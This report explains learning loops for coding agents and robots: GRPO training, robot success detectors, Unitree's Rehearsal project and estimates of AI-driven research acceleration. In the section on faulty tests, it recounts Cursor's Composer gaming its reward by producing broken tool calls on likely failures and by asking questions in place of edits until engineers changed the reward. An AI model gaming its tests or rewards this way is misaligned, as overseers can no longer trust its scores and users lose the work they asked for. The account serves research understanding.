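# One learning loop for software agents, robots and industrial automation: how it would work and how far it is realistic

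## What one learning loop would mean

In artificial intelligence, a learning loop is a cycle in which a system attempts a task, a person or program scores the result, a training procedure changes the system based on the score, and the system tries again. Programs that play board games, prove theorems or write software already improve this way. Some researchers and companies now want to run the same kind of loop on robots, factories and laboratories. A few expect better software agents to train better robots, and the robots' experience to improve the software agents.

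### Act, judge, update, redeploy

AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind, shows the four steps in nearly their purest form. It writes a candidate proof in a formal language, and a proof checker, which is an ordinary program, accepts or rejects it. The training procedure then updates AlphaProof's neural network to make moves that led to accepted proofs more likely, and the updated network starts on the next problems. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that the program began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with the checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

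A robot arm learning to hang a mug on a hook follows the same steps. It reads its camera images and moves. A person, or a program that examines the last image, judges whether the mug is hanging. The training procedure then updates the network, and an engineer or a script copies the new version onto the arm. Unlike a failed proof, though, a dropped mug has to be dealt with before the next attempt, because someone must put it, or a replacement if it broke, back in the starting position. The judgment is also less reliable than a proof checker's exact verdict, since a camera image may not show that the mug is about to slip.

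Most of the field's vocabulary describes these steps. A *policy* is the program or network that chooses the agent's or robot's next action from what it observes. A *rollout* is one recorded attempt, from the start to success, failure or a time limit. The *success check* determines whether the rollout succeeded, and the *reward* is the number the learner uses as a measure of how good the outcome was. A *reset* returns the scene to its starting state. In an *intervention*, a person takes control during a rollout to correct the robot.

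*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy recorded human demonstrations. An operator steers the arm through the mug task many times, and the network learns which movements go with which camera views. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the policy tries actions without a correct answer to copy, and the reward alone determines which actions become more likely. The two combine naturally because RL can't improve a policy that never hangs the mug and so never earns a reward, and imitation can provide the first successes. AlphaProof also started from human examples. Silver and Sutton define RL broadly enough to include a system that adapts only by reading feedback in its current context, so under their definition an "update" need not change any network weights.

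Many recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Their builders start from a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot recordings. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of producing the movement. RT-2 and OpenVLA divide continuous motion into discrete tokens and predict them in sequence, much as a language model predicts words. Others, such as π0, generate a stretch of continuous motion directly.

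A policy can also practise without the real arm, either in a *simulator*, which computes the physics of a scene from hand-written rules, or in a *world model*, a neural network that has learned to predict what will happen after an action. Mistakes in either don't damage hardware, but both get some of the physics wrong. The performance that a policy loses when it moves from simulation to hardware is called the *sim-to-real gap*. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has described a closely related problem. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：在推动物理AI机器人模型研发* (2026), he said that current models match the real world poorly in the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement, and that success rates drop sharply there.

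### The loop around the loop

All of this happens in the *inner loop*, where a policy acts, receives a score and changes. Somebody also has to write the training code, choose the reward, notice that evening light causes errors in the success check, and decide what to try next. This work belongs to the *outer loop*, where a person changes the method, code or tests, reruns the inner loop, and keeps the change if the results improve. One turn of the outer loop may include thousands of rollouts.

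A *coding agent* can take over some of the engineer's work there. It is a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps without a prompt at each one. It operates inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, success checks, acceptance tests and memory. The harness is fixed because an agent that could edit the tests could raise its score without improving the robot. Qin and colleagues include this work under "agentic robots". In their account, agents direct a robot during a task and also gather its data, organise learning experiments and use the evaluations to improve it.

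### Three claims under one name

"One loop" can mean that software agents, robots and industrial plants all use the same model, that they all learn from the same pool of experience, or that software agents do the research that improves the robots. A project can achieve any one of these without the other two, so each claim needs its own evidence.

For the **shared model**, the same weights would have to write code, control a robot arm and perhaps adjust a chemical plant. There is some evidence that one model can do at least the first two. Qin and colleagues cite a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on 42 simulated manipulation tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark. Without task-specific fine-tuning, it succeeded 22.48% of the time, against 19.34% for the best of the specially trained robot policies in the comparison. That is a striking result for a model that wasn't built to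 control robots, though it still failed nearly four times in five. But using a model on a robot doesn't improve the model. To show mutual improvement, researchers would have to train the same model with and without robot experience, using the same amount of compute, and find that the robot experience made it better at software. They would also have to run the reverse test, to find whether software experience made it better at controlling robots.

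A **shared pool of experience** requires less. Rollouts from many sources go into one store, and several models train on it while keeping their own weights. Robotics already has such pools. Open X-Embodiment, for example, collects recordings from different robots, and a policy called RT-1-X was trained on its data. The test is whether each model does better with the pool than with only its own share of the data. A positive result for a pool of robot arm data would be weak evidence that records of software work help a robot, or that either kind of data helps a model control a distillation column.

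In **automated research**, coding agents run the outer loop for robots. The agent and the robot need not share weights or training data, and the robot's policy can be a small network that doesn't use language. Evidence that this works would be a higher success rate on real hardware than engineers achieve with the same robot time, measured on objects and tasks the agent never used in its experiments. Improving a robot's training doesn't improve the coding agent itself unless somebody trains it on the record of those experiments.

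### Who proposes what

Language models learned from human text. In the 2025 essay that named the "era of experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that the text that can still improve a strong model is nearly used up, and that a system that imitates people is unlikely to go far beyond them. In their view, any new source of data has to improve as the learner improves. Experience meets this requirement because a stronger agent attempts harder tasks and gets results that a weaker one would never have seen.

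They then distinguish two kinds of reward. Developers often train language models on *prejudgement*, in which an expert rates what the model proposes before anyone has tried it. This limits the model to what the rater can appreciate. A *grounded* reward measures a consequence, such as an exam result or the strength of a material. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good, rather than rating the recipe. By the same reasoning, a technician who ticks a box because the mug is hanging gives the robot a grounded reward, even though the loop still needs the technician.

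Silver and Sutton acknowledge the concern that an agent optimizing one measured signal will be hard to steer. They suggest using a neural network as the reward function. It would select and combine signals to suit the user's goal, then adjust to how satisfied the user is. This would let a small amount of human feedback direct much more autonomous learning.

The essay's argument is strongest for tasks whose results are easy to check, and its best example is formal mathematics. It acknowledges that earlier RL systems, which mastered Go and StarCraft in simulation, never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. It predicts that agents that can operate computers, together with newer RL methods, will do so. It discusses physical work in a few lines, suggesting that a scientific agent might point a telescope or control a laboratory arm, and describes the time that real-world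 actions take as a possible "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. Citing the essay in support of a unified loop across software and industry goes well beyond what it says, because it doesn't propose a single model or a common pool for code and robots.

Core Automation, a start-up that the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek founded in 2026, belongs under automated research. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, it aims to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", beginning with its own research. It also wants to develop new learning algorithms and an architecture that scales better than the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its link to robots is weaker. In January, before the launch, Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) listed business processes,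 software and robotics among the intended uses. Business-process automation usually means office work, and neither article gives factory automation as an aim, so the company's name shouldn't be taken as evidence of one.

Unitree comes closest to proposing the loop for robots. On 22 October 2026 Wang presented a project called Unitree Rehearsal, and Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides* describes its steps. AI agents search for research papers and write control code for the robots. They test the code and train in simulation, and the best results move to real robots. A separate evaluation system grades the outcome, with human input when necessary, and the grade is used in the next round. Báo Mới's *Robot hình người sắp biết tự viết mã, tự cải thiện* reports that Wang called the project the company's most important initiative of the year and that the final aim is a fully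 automatic cycle.

Scoring is the step whose automation is least settled, and reports of Wang's speeches differ on who does it. In August, Lianhe Zaobao described AI writing the code and people scoring it, while etnet's *【ＡＩ】王興興：推動物理AI機器人模型自主進化，料具身智能「ChatGPT時刻」最快2-3年到來* (2026) described AI and people scoring together. In October, IT之家's *宇树科技王兴兴：我很害怕浪费每一天，这代人有希望把人形机器人生产力提升到下一个台阶* (2026) described an AI model doing the scoring. But Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能最快明年迎ChatGPT时刻* (2026), covering the same October speech, described people still giving an occasional push, a tick and some feedback. The plan may have changed between August and October, or Wang may have spoken loosely.

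The October event covered two of the three claims. Besides Rehearsal, Unitree showed robots that used GPT-6 to plan routes and paint without task-specific training. That demonstration involved a general model controlling a robot, while Rehearsal involves AI agents doing the engineers' work, so success at one would not establish the other. Xataka regards what Unitree has disclosed as closer to a proof of concept, and says the company still has to demonstrate training efficiency, transfer of skills and real-world success.

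### Closed, self-improving and compounding

Engineers call a system closed-loop if its output feeds back into its input, and Rehearsal meets that definition. A stricter definition is more useful for automation, where a loop is *closed* only if a full cycle needs no person. A loop is *self-improving* if its scores on a fixed test rise from cycle to cycle. A loop can have either property without the other. For example, a robot that needs three attendants can still improve every day.

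A loop is *compounding* when each round starts from a better system and, because of that, makes the next gain easier or larger. One way to check for this is to count the robot-hours needed for each halving of the failure rate. Suppose a policy goes from failing 40% of the time to 20% in 100 hours. If the next halving takes 200 hours and the one after that 400, the loop is still improving itself, but with diminishing returns. Compounding would look more like 100, 70 and 50 hours. One reason to expect diminishing returns is that a better policy produces fewer failures to learn from. Twenty rollouts contain about eight failures when the policy fails 40% of the time, and only about one when it fails 5% of the time.

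Wang does claim compounding. He said at a forum in November that the automated loop "will accelerate like a snowball", according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). In August, according to etnet, he had said that stronger base models, more data from more sources and more robots in use would drive it. The base models are a doubtful item on that list. If another company builds the model, as OpenAI builds GPT-6, a jump after an upgrade comes from outside the loop, so a fair test for compounding would hold the model constant.

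More robots in use would create a real feedback loop, but the robots have to improve before customers can supply the data that would improve them. Wang said limited efficiency and capability are the main reason his humanoids aren't yet widespread in factories and homes. A company fleet, meaning a group of robots whose experience trains one shared policy or research effort, is a way around this, and Wang called 10,000 robots for testing and evaluation "entirely manageable". At one attempt a minute around the clock, a single robot would need about 190 years to make a hundred million attempts, the number of proofs that AlphaProof generated. Ten thousand robots would need about a week. A fleet that size would loosen the brake Silver and Sutton describe for skills with short trials, but not for drug trials or anything else that is inherently slow. For now, the feedback loop is a forecast. Wang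 said at the same forum that automated self-improvement has come more slowly in robotics, including at Unitree, than in large AI models.

### The human jobs that may remain

Claims that a robot "improves itself" are easier to assess with a list of the work that people may still be doing around it.

| Job | What a person does | Sign that the job has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Steers the robot through a task so that imitation learning has something to copy | New skills begin without new recordings |
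| Outcome labels | Decides whether each rollout succeeded | An automatic check agrees with people on rollouts it has not seen before |
| Resets | Puts the objects, and sometimes the robot, back in place | The robot or a fixture restores the scene, even after a bad failure |
| Interventions | Takes control when a rollout goes wrong | The robot recovers or stops safely alone |
| Repairs | Replaces worn parts and recalibrates cameras and joints | Long runs need no technician |
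| Choice of tasks | Decides what to practise and what counts as success | The system picks its own practice, and results improve on tasks that users care about |

The jobs grow at different rates. People choose tasks occasionally and record demonstrations roughly once per skill, but every rollout needs a label and a reset. If each of Unitree's 10,000 hypothetical test robots finished an attempt every minute, and a person took five seconds to mark each attempt, marking would keep more than 800 people constantly busy, not counting resets.

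## How software agents learn from their own results

The learning loop is fastest in programming because a computer can run and check a proposed solution without human help. Coding agents learn in the inner loop and can also run the outer loop.

### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose an online shop charges tax twice. Engineers can turn the bug into a training task by packaging the faulty code with tests that pass only if the total includes tax once. The model then attempts the repair several times, each time in a fresh copy of the code. Notes by AI Engineer on a 2025 talk about Cursor, a code editor whose maker trains its own models, describe this arrangement. Every attempt starts with the same request and environment, and the agent chooses among about ten tools to read, edit and search files, look up code warnings and run terminal commands.

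Say the model makes eight attempts and two pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.433. The training program then calculates an *advantage* for each attempt, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (score of the attempt − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The program adjusts the network's weights to make every token in the two passing attempts more likely and every token in the six failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It also limits the size of each update so that one odd group can't change the model much. The updated model then makes new attempts, usually at other tasks. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

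Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to whichever result is rarer:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them. Trainers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and harder tasks as it improves.

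Older RL methods often train a second network, called a value network, to predict how well an attempt will go. Comparing attempts with one another removes the need for this network. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave an early demonstration of training agents without a value network. Their method, LOOP, keeps only one copy of the language model in memory. They used it to train a 32-billion-parameter agent in AppWorld, a test environment where an agent operates several apps through their programming interfaces. The agent beat OpenAI's much larger o1 by 9 percentage points. During training, it learned to consult the documentation and recover from setbacks.

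A single score for a whole attempt doesn't show which steps helped. If a passing attempt included ten useless file searches, their tokens get +1.73 as well, and only the average over many attempts separates the useful steps from the rest. Microsoft's *Outcome-driven learning systems* (2026) describes ECHO, a method that lets the model learn more from each attempt. In one recorded attempt, 4,659 of the 5,247 tokens available for learning were the computer's replies to the agent. Standard training ignores those replies, whereas ECHO also trains the model to predict them, which gives it a simple world model of the computer it works on. Microsoft reports that the success rate on unseen terminal tasks roughly doubled, while scores on the training tasks barely moved. The extra signal needs a small weight, since one model collapsed at 0.05 but trained stably at 0.005. The figures for ECHO come from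 Microsoft, which developed the method.

### What makes the cycle fast

Software has four properties that help here, and the first is that it can be reset exactly. Each task runs in a container, which is an isolated copy of the files and programs it needs. Deleting the container and starting another restores the starting state completely. OpenEnv, a shared standard that Microsoft has joined, gives every environment the same basic commands for resetting it, taking a step and reading its state. Resets need to be exact because the advantage is calculated by comparing attempts. If the mug stands two centimetres further left on a robot's fifth attempt, part of the difference in score is due to luck.

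Running the tests takes computer time but no human attention. Copies of the agent can also run in parallel, so eight ten-minute attempts take ten minutes on eight machines, while a single robot would need eighty minutes plus the time to put the mug back between attempts. An engineer who doubts a result can rerun the same commands and will usually see the same outcome, unless the program depends on timing or an outside network.

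Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor give a similar explanation for why RL suits coding. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, they say that a faithful simulation is much easier to build for a coding agent than for a robot. They say the hard part is simulating the person giving the instructions.

### Learning from people at work

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on interactions with real users. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into rewards. After updating the weights, Cursor runs the new version through a fixed set of tests to catch anything that has become worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

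The short cycle also keeps the data relevant. Feedback on an old version's edits is less useful for training a new version that would have made different edits. With a five-hour cycle, almost all the feedback is about the version being trained. The feedback is still noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say it takes large batches to make progress.

They measured the result in an A/B test, which compares outcomes for users given different versions. For Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These modest gains were measured on people's own work rather than on a benchmark. The post doesn't include the number of cycles that produced them, so the results can't show whether each round made the next gain easier.

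Users supply the outcome labels here as a by-product of their work, usually within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because the user will be judging a finished result.

### When the tests are wrong

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to open a file. Composer learned to produce such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Under the advantage formula, a failed attempt makes its own tokens less likely, while a discarded one has no effect. Training therefore made failed attempts with valid calls less likely, and some of that probability shifted to broken calls. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

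In a subtler case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward reversed the trend, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the engineers hadn't noticed and changed the reward formula.

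Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is less likely to go unnoticed in live use, because real users object when they don't get what they need, while a simulated test records a higher score. Their argument is plausible for failures that users notice quickly. But Cursor caught the clarifying questions through monitoring, and the reward had encouraged them.

Tests can also be wrong without any model exploiting them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions, so some of the models' apparent failures were correct answers. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said the benchmark had lost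 its value as a measure of coding ability.

The same kind of fault does more damage in training than in a benchmark. Suppose three of the eight tax repairs are correct, but the tests reject one because it names a variable differently. That repair's advantage falls from +1.29 to −0.58, and the update makes a correct solution less likely. A test that accepts a bad solution makes that solution more likely. Random test errors partly cancel out over thousands of groups, but training reinforces any behavior that reliably exploits a consistent error. A robot's success check can cause the same problem.

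### Agents that rewrite the training code

In all these examples, people still wrote the training code. In Autoresearch, a small project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, a coding agent does that work. According to Garry's List, three of the project's files matter. One stays fixed, the agent edits another, and a person writes plain-language instructions in the third. The agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks its score. It then keeps or discards the change and tries another. It can run about a hundred experiments in a night.

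The five-minute limit lets the agent compare very different ideas. A larger network may learn more from each step, but it also completes fewer steps, and the score reflects both. The limit also favours methods that improve quickly, since the agent will discard one that would have given better results after an hour. The best settings depend on the chip too, because a faster chip completes more training in five minutes.

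Karpathy thinks the approach will work far beyond this example. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that a swarm of agents could improve any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient substitute, such as the score of a smaller network. The current version has one agent following one line of experiments, and he wants many agents working in parallel, like a research community. His condition excludes many metrics. If each result takes a month, an agent gets only twelve experiments a year on each test site, and a substitute helps only if it ranks ideas in the same order as the real measure. Other researchers have since connected coding agents to real robots, where every score requires time on a robot.

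The same keep-or-discard rule can improve an agent without training any network. Microsoft's SkillOpt edits a single document of instructions for a language model. It keeps an edit only if the score improves on held-out validation tasks, which guards against instructions that work only on the practice tasks. Microsoft reports that this raised a leading model's accuracy by more than 20 points across six benchmarks.

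### How much of AI research is automated

The outer loop is far larger inside AI companies, and its progress is harder to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, its language model, was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. But code volume is a poor guide to research progress, since one well-chosen experiment can matter more than thousands of lines of code.

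Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research and development that AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic used, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI collaborated closely or led in more than 90% of the work, but it ran the whole process alone in none of it. Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other work records, so the figure would be too high if Claude tends to overrate its part in a task.

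A share of the work is also a poor measure of speed. If the 26% took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI helps with much of the rest too, so the true effect could be larger, but it has to be measured separately. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, followed with an outside estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute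 wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

This is compatible with Anthropic's September finding, because if AI accounts for 80% of a speed-up from 1 to 1.9, its contribution is a speed-up of about 1.7, which is less than twofold. The estimates also used different models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR explained that its figure was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't yet released.

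The 1.9 figure is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

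### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI could double the pace of research once, but the pace will keep rising only if the gains compound. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies a strict form of this called self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even when outside inputs, such as staff and training compute, stop growing.

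Their condition for it multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each of the three quantities is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Algorithms are estimated to have become three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled, so the return to research is 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Based on past models, the effect of better algorithms on capability is estimated at about 6.5. The effect of capability on research productivity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one ECI point higher has to make research about 15% more productive.

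Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been around 9% for each point on the index. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the index score of Claude models had risen by 16 points since February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. To reach 15% a point, the gain would have had to be more than ninefold.

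The calculation is rough, and its errors go in both directions. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments need computing time as well as labour. However, an average since early 2025 hides any recent increase, and the authors think the effect of each additional point is growing. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but could become so in the near future. METR's finding is consistent with this conclusion, because AI can double the pace of progress without making it rise indefinitely.

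An acceleration could also end after it starts, because AI may improve one part of the training process until another part limits the whole. Some parts have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to verify, and they think an acceleration confined to such tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software, games and mathematics could advance quickly while fields with results that are harder to verify lag behind. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic progress can be met even if AI improves only at finding better algorithms, so AI could speed up AI research while robots improve no faster than before.

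## Judging success and resetting the scene on a real robot

Robots have no equivalent of the tests that score a coding agent's work, because a program has to use camera images, joint positions and, on some arms, force readings to infer whether a mug is on its hook. A failed attempt also leaves the scene changed until somebody restores it.

Adding cameras doesn't always make success visible. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) simulated a two-armed robot that pushes a peg into a socket. None of the four camera views showed whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so they added a bonus when a signal from the simulator showed that it had. A real robot would need a sensor in the socket.

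### People, sensors and trained judges

The simplest way to check success is to have a person watch each attempt and mark whether it succeeded. Researchers usually treat these labels as correct, but people can't always tell what happened from a video. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), a person labelled 200 clips from public robot datasets and found 65 too ambiguous to judge.

A hand-built sensor, such as a switch behind the hook, gives an immediate result without anyone watching. But it measures only one thing, so the switch would also close if the gripper pressed on an empty hook. Each new task needs its own hardware or rules.

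A learned detector is a network trained on labeled attempts. RoboJev takes ten frames of an attempt, plus the last frame from any other cameras, and outputs a probability of success. On 268 recordings from a type of robot it had trained on, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2%. On 459 recordings from unfamiliar labs and robots, balanced accuracy fell to 78.2%. The same model scored 79.4% before any robot training, so what it learned from that training didn't transfer to unfamiliar settings.

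Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, can also judge attempts without special training. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% on the familiar robot from only four frames, though its difference from RoboJev could be chance. In January, *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 VLMs on rating 2,831 attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The older GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average, but by 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another. A team that tests such a judge on one robot therefore learns little about how well it will work on another. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a VLM without special training too inaccurate for their robot, so they fine-tuned it on labelled attempts from that robot.

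Training a judge requires examples of failure, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failures from these demonstrations by pairing a video with an instruction it didn't match, such as "clean the pot" for a robot putting a pepper in a pot, or by cutting the video off before the end. Without these examples in training, the average error of their smaller judge rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

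### Counting the steps left

Ghasemipour and colleagues found a way to get both a reward and a success detector from successful demonstrations alone. If a demonstration reaches its goal at step 80, the frame at step 50 has 30 steps to go, and nobody has to label it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM on two tasks, copying the demonstrated actions and predicting the number of steps to go. If *d* is the average number of steps the model predicts, then:

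reward for an action = *d* before the action − *d* after it

success = *d* is at or below a very small number of steps

Suppose a robot is pushing a blue block towards a red one, and the model predicts 30 steps to go. A push that lowers the prediction to 27 scores +3, while one that sends the block sideways and raises the prediction to 45 scores −15. In one recorded peg insertion, the prediction spread towards longer times as soon as the socket began to slip from the gripper, although the slip was barely visible in one wrist camera and invisible in the others.

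This reward gives the learner feedback at every step, whereas a coding agent often gets one score for a whole attempt. It also discourages pointless motion. If the rewards are simply added up, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the starting *d* minus the final *d*, so pushing a block back and forth adds nothing to the total. In practice, Ghasemipour and colleagues discount later rewards by 10% a step, so roughly the next ten steps carry most of the weight.

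They also found that using a threshold on *d* was much more reliable than training the model to answer whether the task was done. Lee and colleagues saw a similar difference in simulation, where policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, and policies trained on learned yes-or-no scores did much worse.

For the practice phase, Ghasemipour and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model to judge success, so updates to the policy couldn't change its judgments. Three or four real robot arms pushed blocks around tables, following instructions the system chose. An attempt ended when the frozen copy detected success, time ran out or the operator stopped it. The learning algorithm then made each action more or less likely according to the discounted rewards that followed it.

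One person watched all the arms and gave no labels. Their job was to reset a table when a block fell off or when nobody had shuffled the blocks for three to five minutes.

| Task | Robots | Running time | Success rate | Gain per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push one block to another | 3 or 4 | about 20 hours | 62–63% to 87–88% | 0.3–0.4 points |
| Push a toy banana to a named place | 2 | about 8 hours | 63% to 85% | 1.4 points |

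Practice improved the block-pushing policies more than extra demonstrations did. Policies trained on 20% and 80% of the demonstration data started at about the same success rate, and practice that added only about 3% more episodes then raised it by 25 points. In simulation, practice episodes numbering a tenth of the demonstrations raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

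The banana result is more surprising because neither the policy nor the judge had trained on a banana, which spins when an arm pushes it in the wrong place. The banana policy started from one that had already practised with blocks, but its faster gain isn't evidence that practice compounds, because the task was also different and nobody ran the same practice from an unpractised policy.

These tasks suit a camera-based judge because the objects lie flat on a table in full view. Ghasemipour and colleagues also warn that the judge may misclassify failures unlike anything in the demonstrations, and that the success rate can fall if practice continues after it peaks. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop the practice, preferably using a measure of success other than the reward.

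### When half the rewards are wrong

A success detector that is right 95% of the time can still reward as many failures as successes during training if the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose the detector is equally accurate on successes and failures, and the policy succeeds in 5% of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed, and the detector rewards an average of 47.5 of them. It also rewards 5% of the 950 failures, which is another 47.5 on average.

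In general, if *p* is the policy's success rate, *t* the share of successes that the detector accepts and *f* the share of failures that it accepts:

share of rewarded attempts that failed = (1 − *p*)*f* ÷ [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The table also includes a detector that is right 78.2% of the time, which is RoboJev's balanced accuracy in unfamiliar labs. This again assumes that the detector is equally accurate on successes and failures.

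| Policy's success rate | Rewarded attempts that failed (95% detector) | Rewarded attempts that failed (78.2% detector) | Unrewarded attempts that succeeded (95% detector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 84% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 17% | 53% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 22% | 5% |
| 80% | 1.3% | 6.5% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 50% |

As the policy improves, its rewards become more reliable even if the detector stays the same. This is another reason to start from demonstrations, since a policy that already succeeds half the time gets far more accurate rewards than one that succeeds in one attempt in twenty. But the detector's failure labels become less reliable as the policy improves. At 95% success, half the attempts it marks as failures are actually successes, just when real failures are scarce and most worth studying. The success rate measured by the detector is also misleading, since it would be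 5% for a policy that always fails and 95% for one that never fails.

How much harm this does depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning, random errors partly cancel out, as they do with faulty software tests, but the robot needs more attempts, which are expensive. Guo and colleagues instead train the policy to copy every attempt the judge accepts, so it also copies failures the judge accepts by mistake. Real errors often aren't random. In Luo, Xu and colleagues' *CriticHack* (2026), an automatic success test for a drawer-opening task accepted 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer and only 73% of the successes.

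False positives also tend to harm learning more than missed successes do, according to experiments in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) and, for a video game, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024). One likely reason is that a weak policy fails so often that even a low error rate on failures produces many false rewards. A stricter detector can therefore help even if it misses more successes. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time and the detector accepts 70% of successes and 1% of failures, about a fifth of the rewarded attempts are failures. Guo and colleagues' judge accepts an attempt only when the model's probability for "yes" exceeds a chosen threshold, so raising the threshold makes it stricter.

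Lee and colleagues compared judges on a real arm, starting from policies about as weak as the one in this example. The success rate for moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 75% with rewards from a person, to 50% with their own trained judge, and to 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. For opening a drawer, it rose from 10% to 90%, 80% and 45%, respectively. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between 75% and 50% is five trials and could be partly luck, but the gap between 75% and 10% is too large to be explained by luck.

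### Putting the scene back

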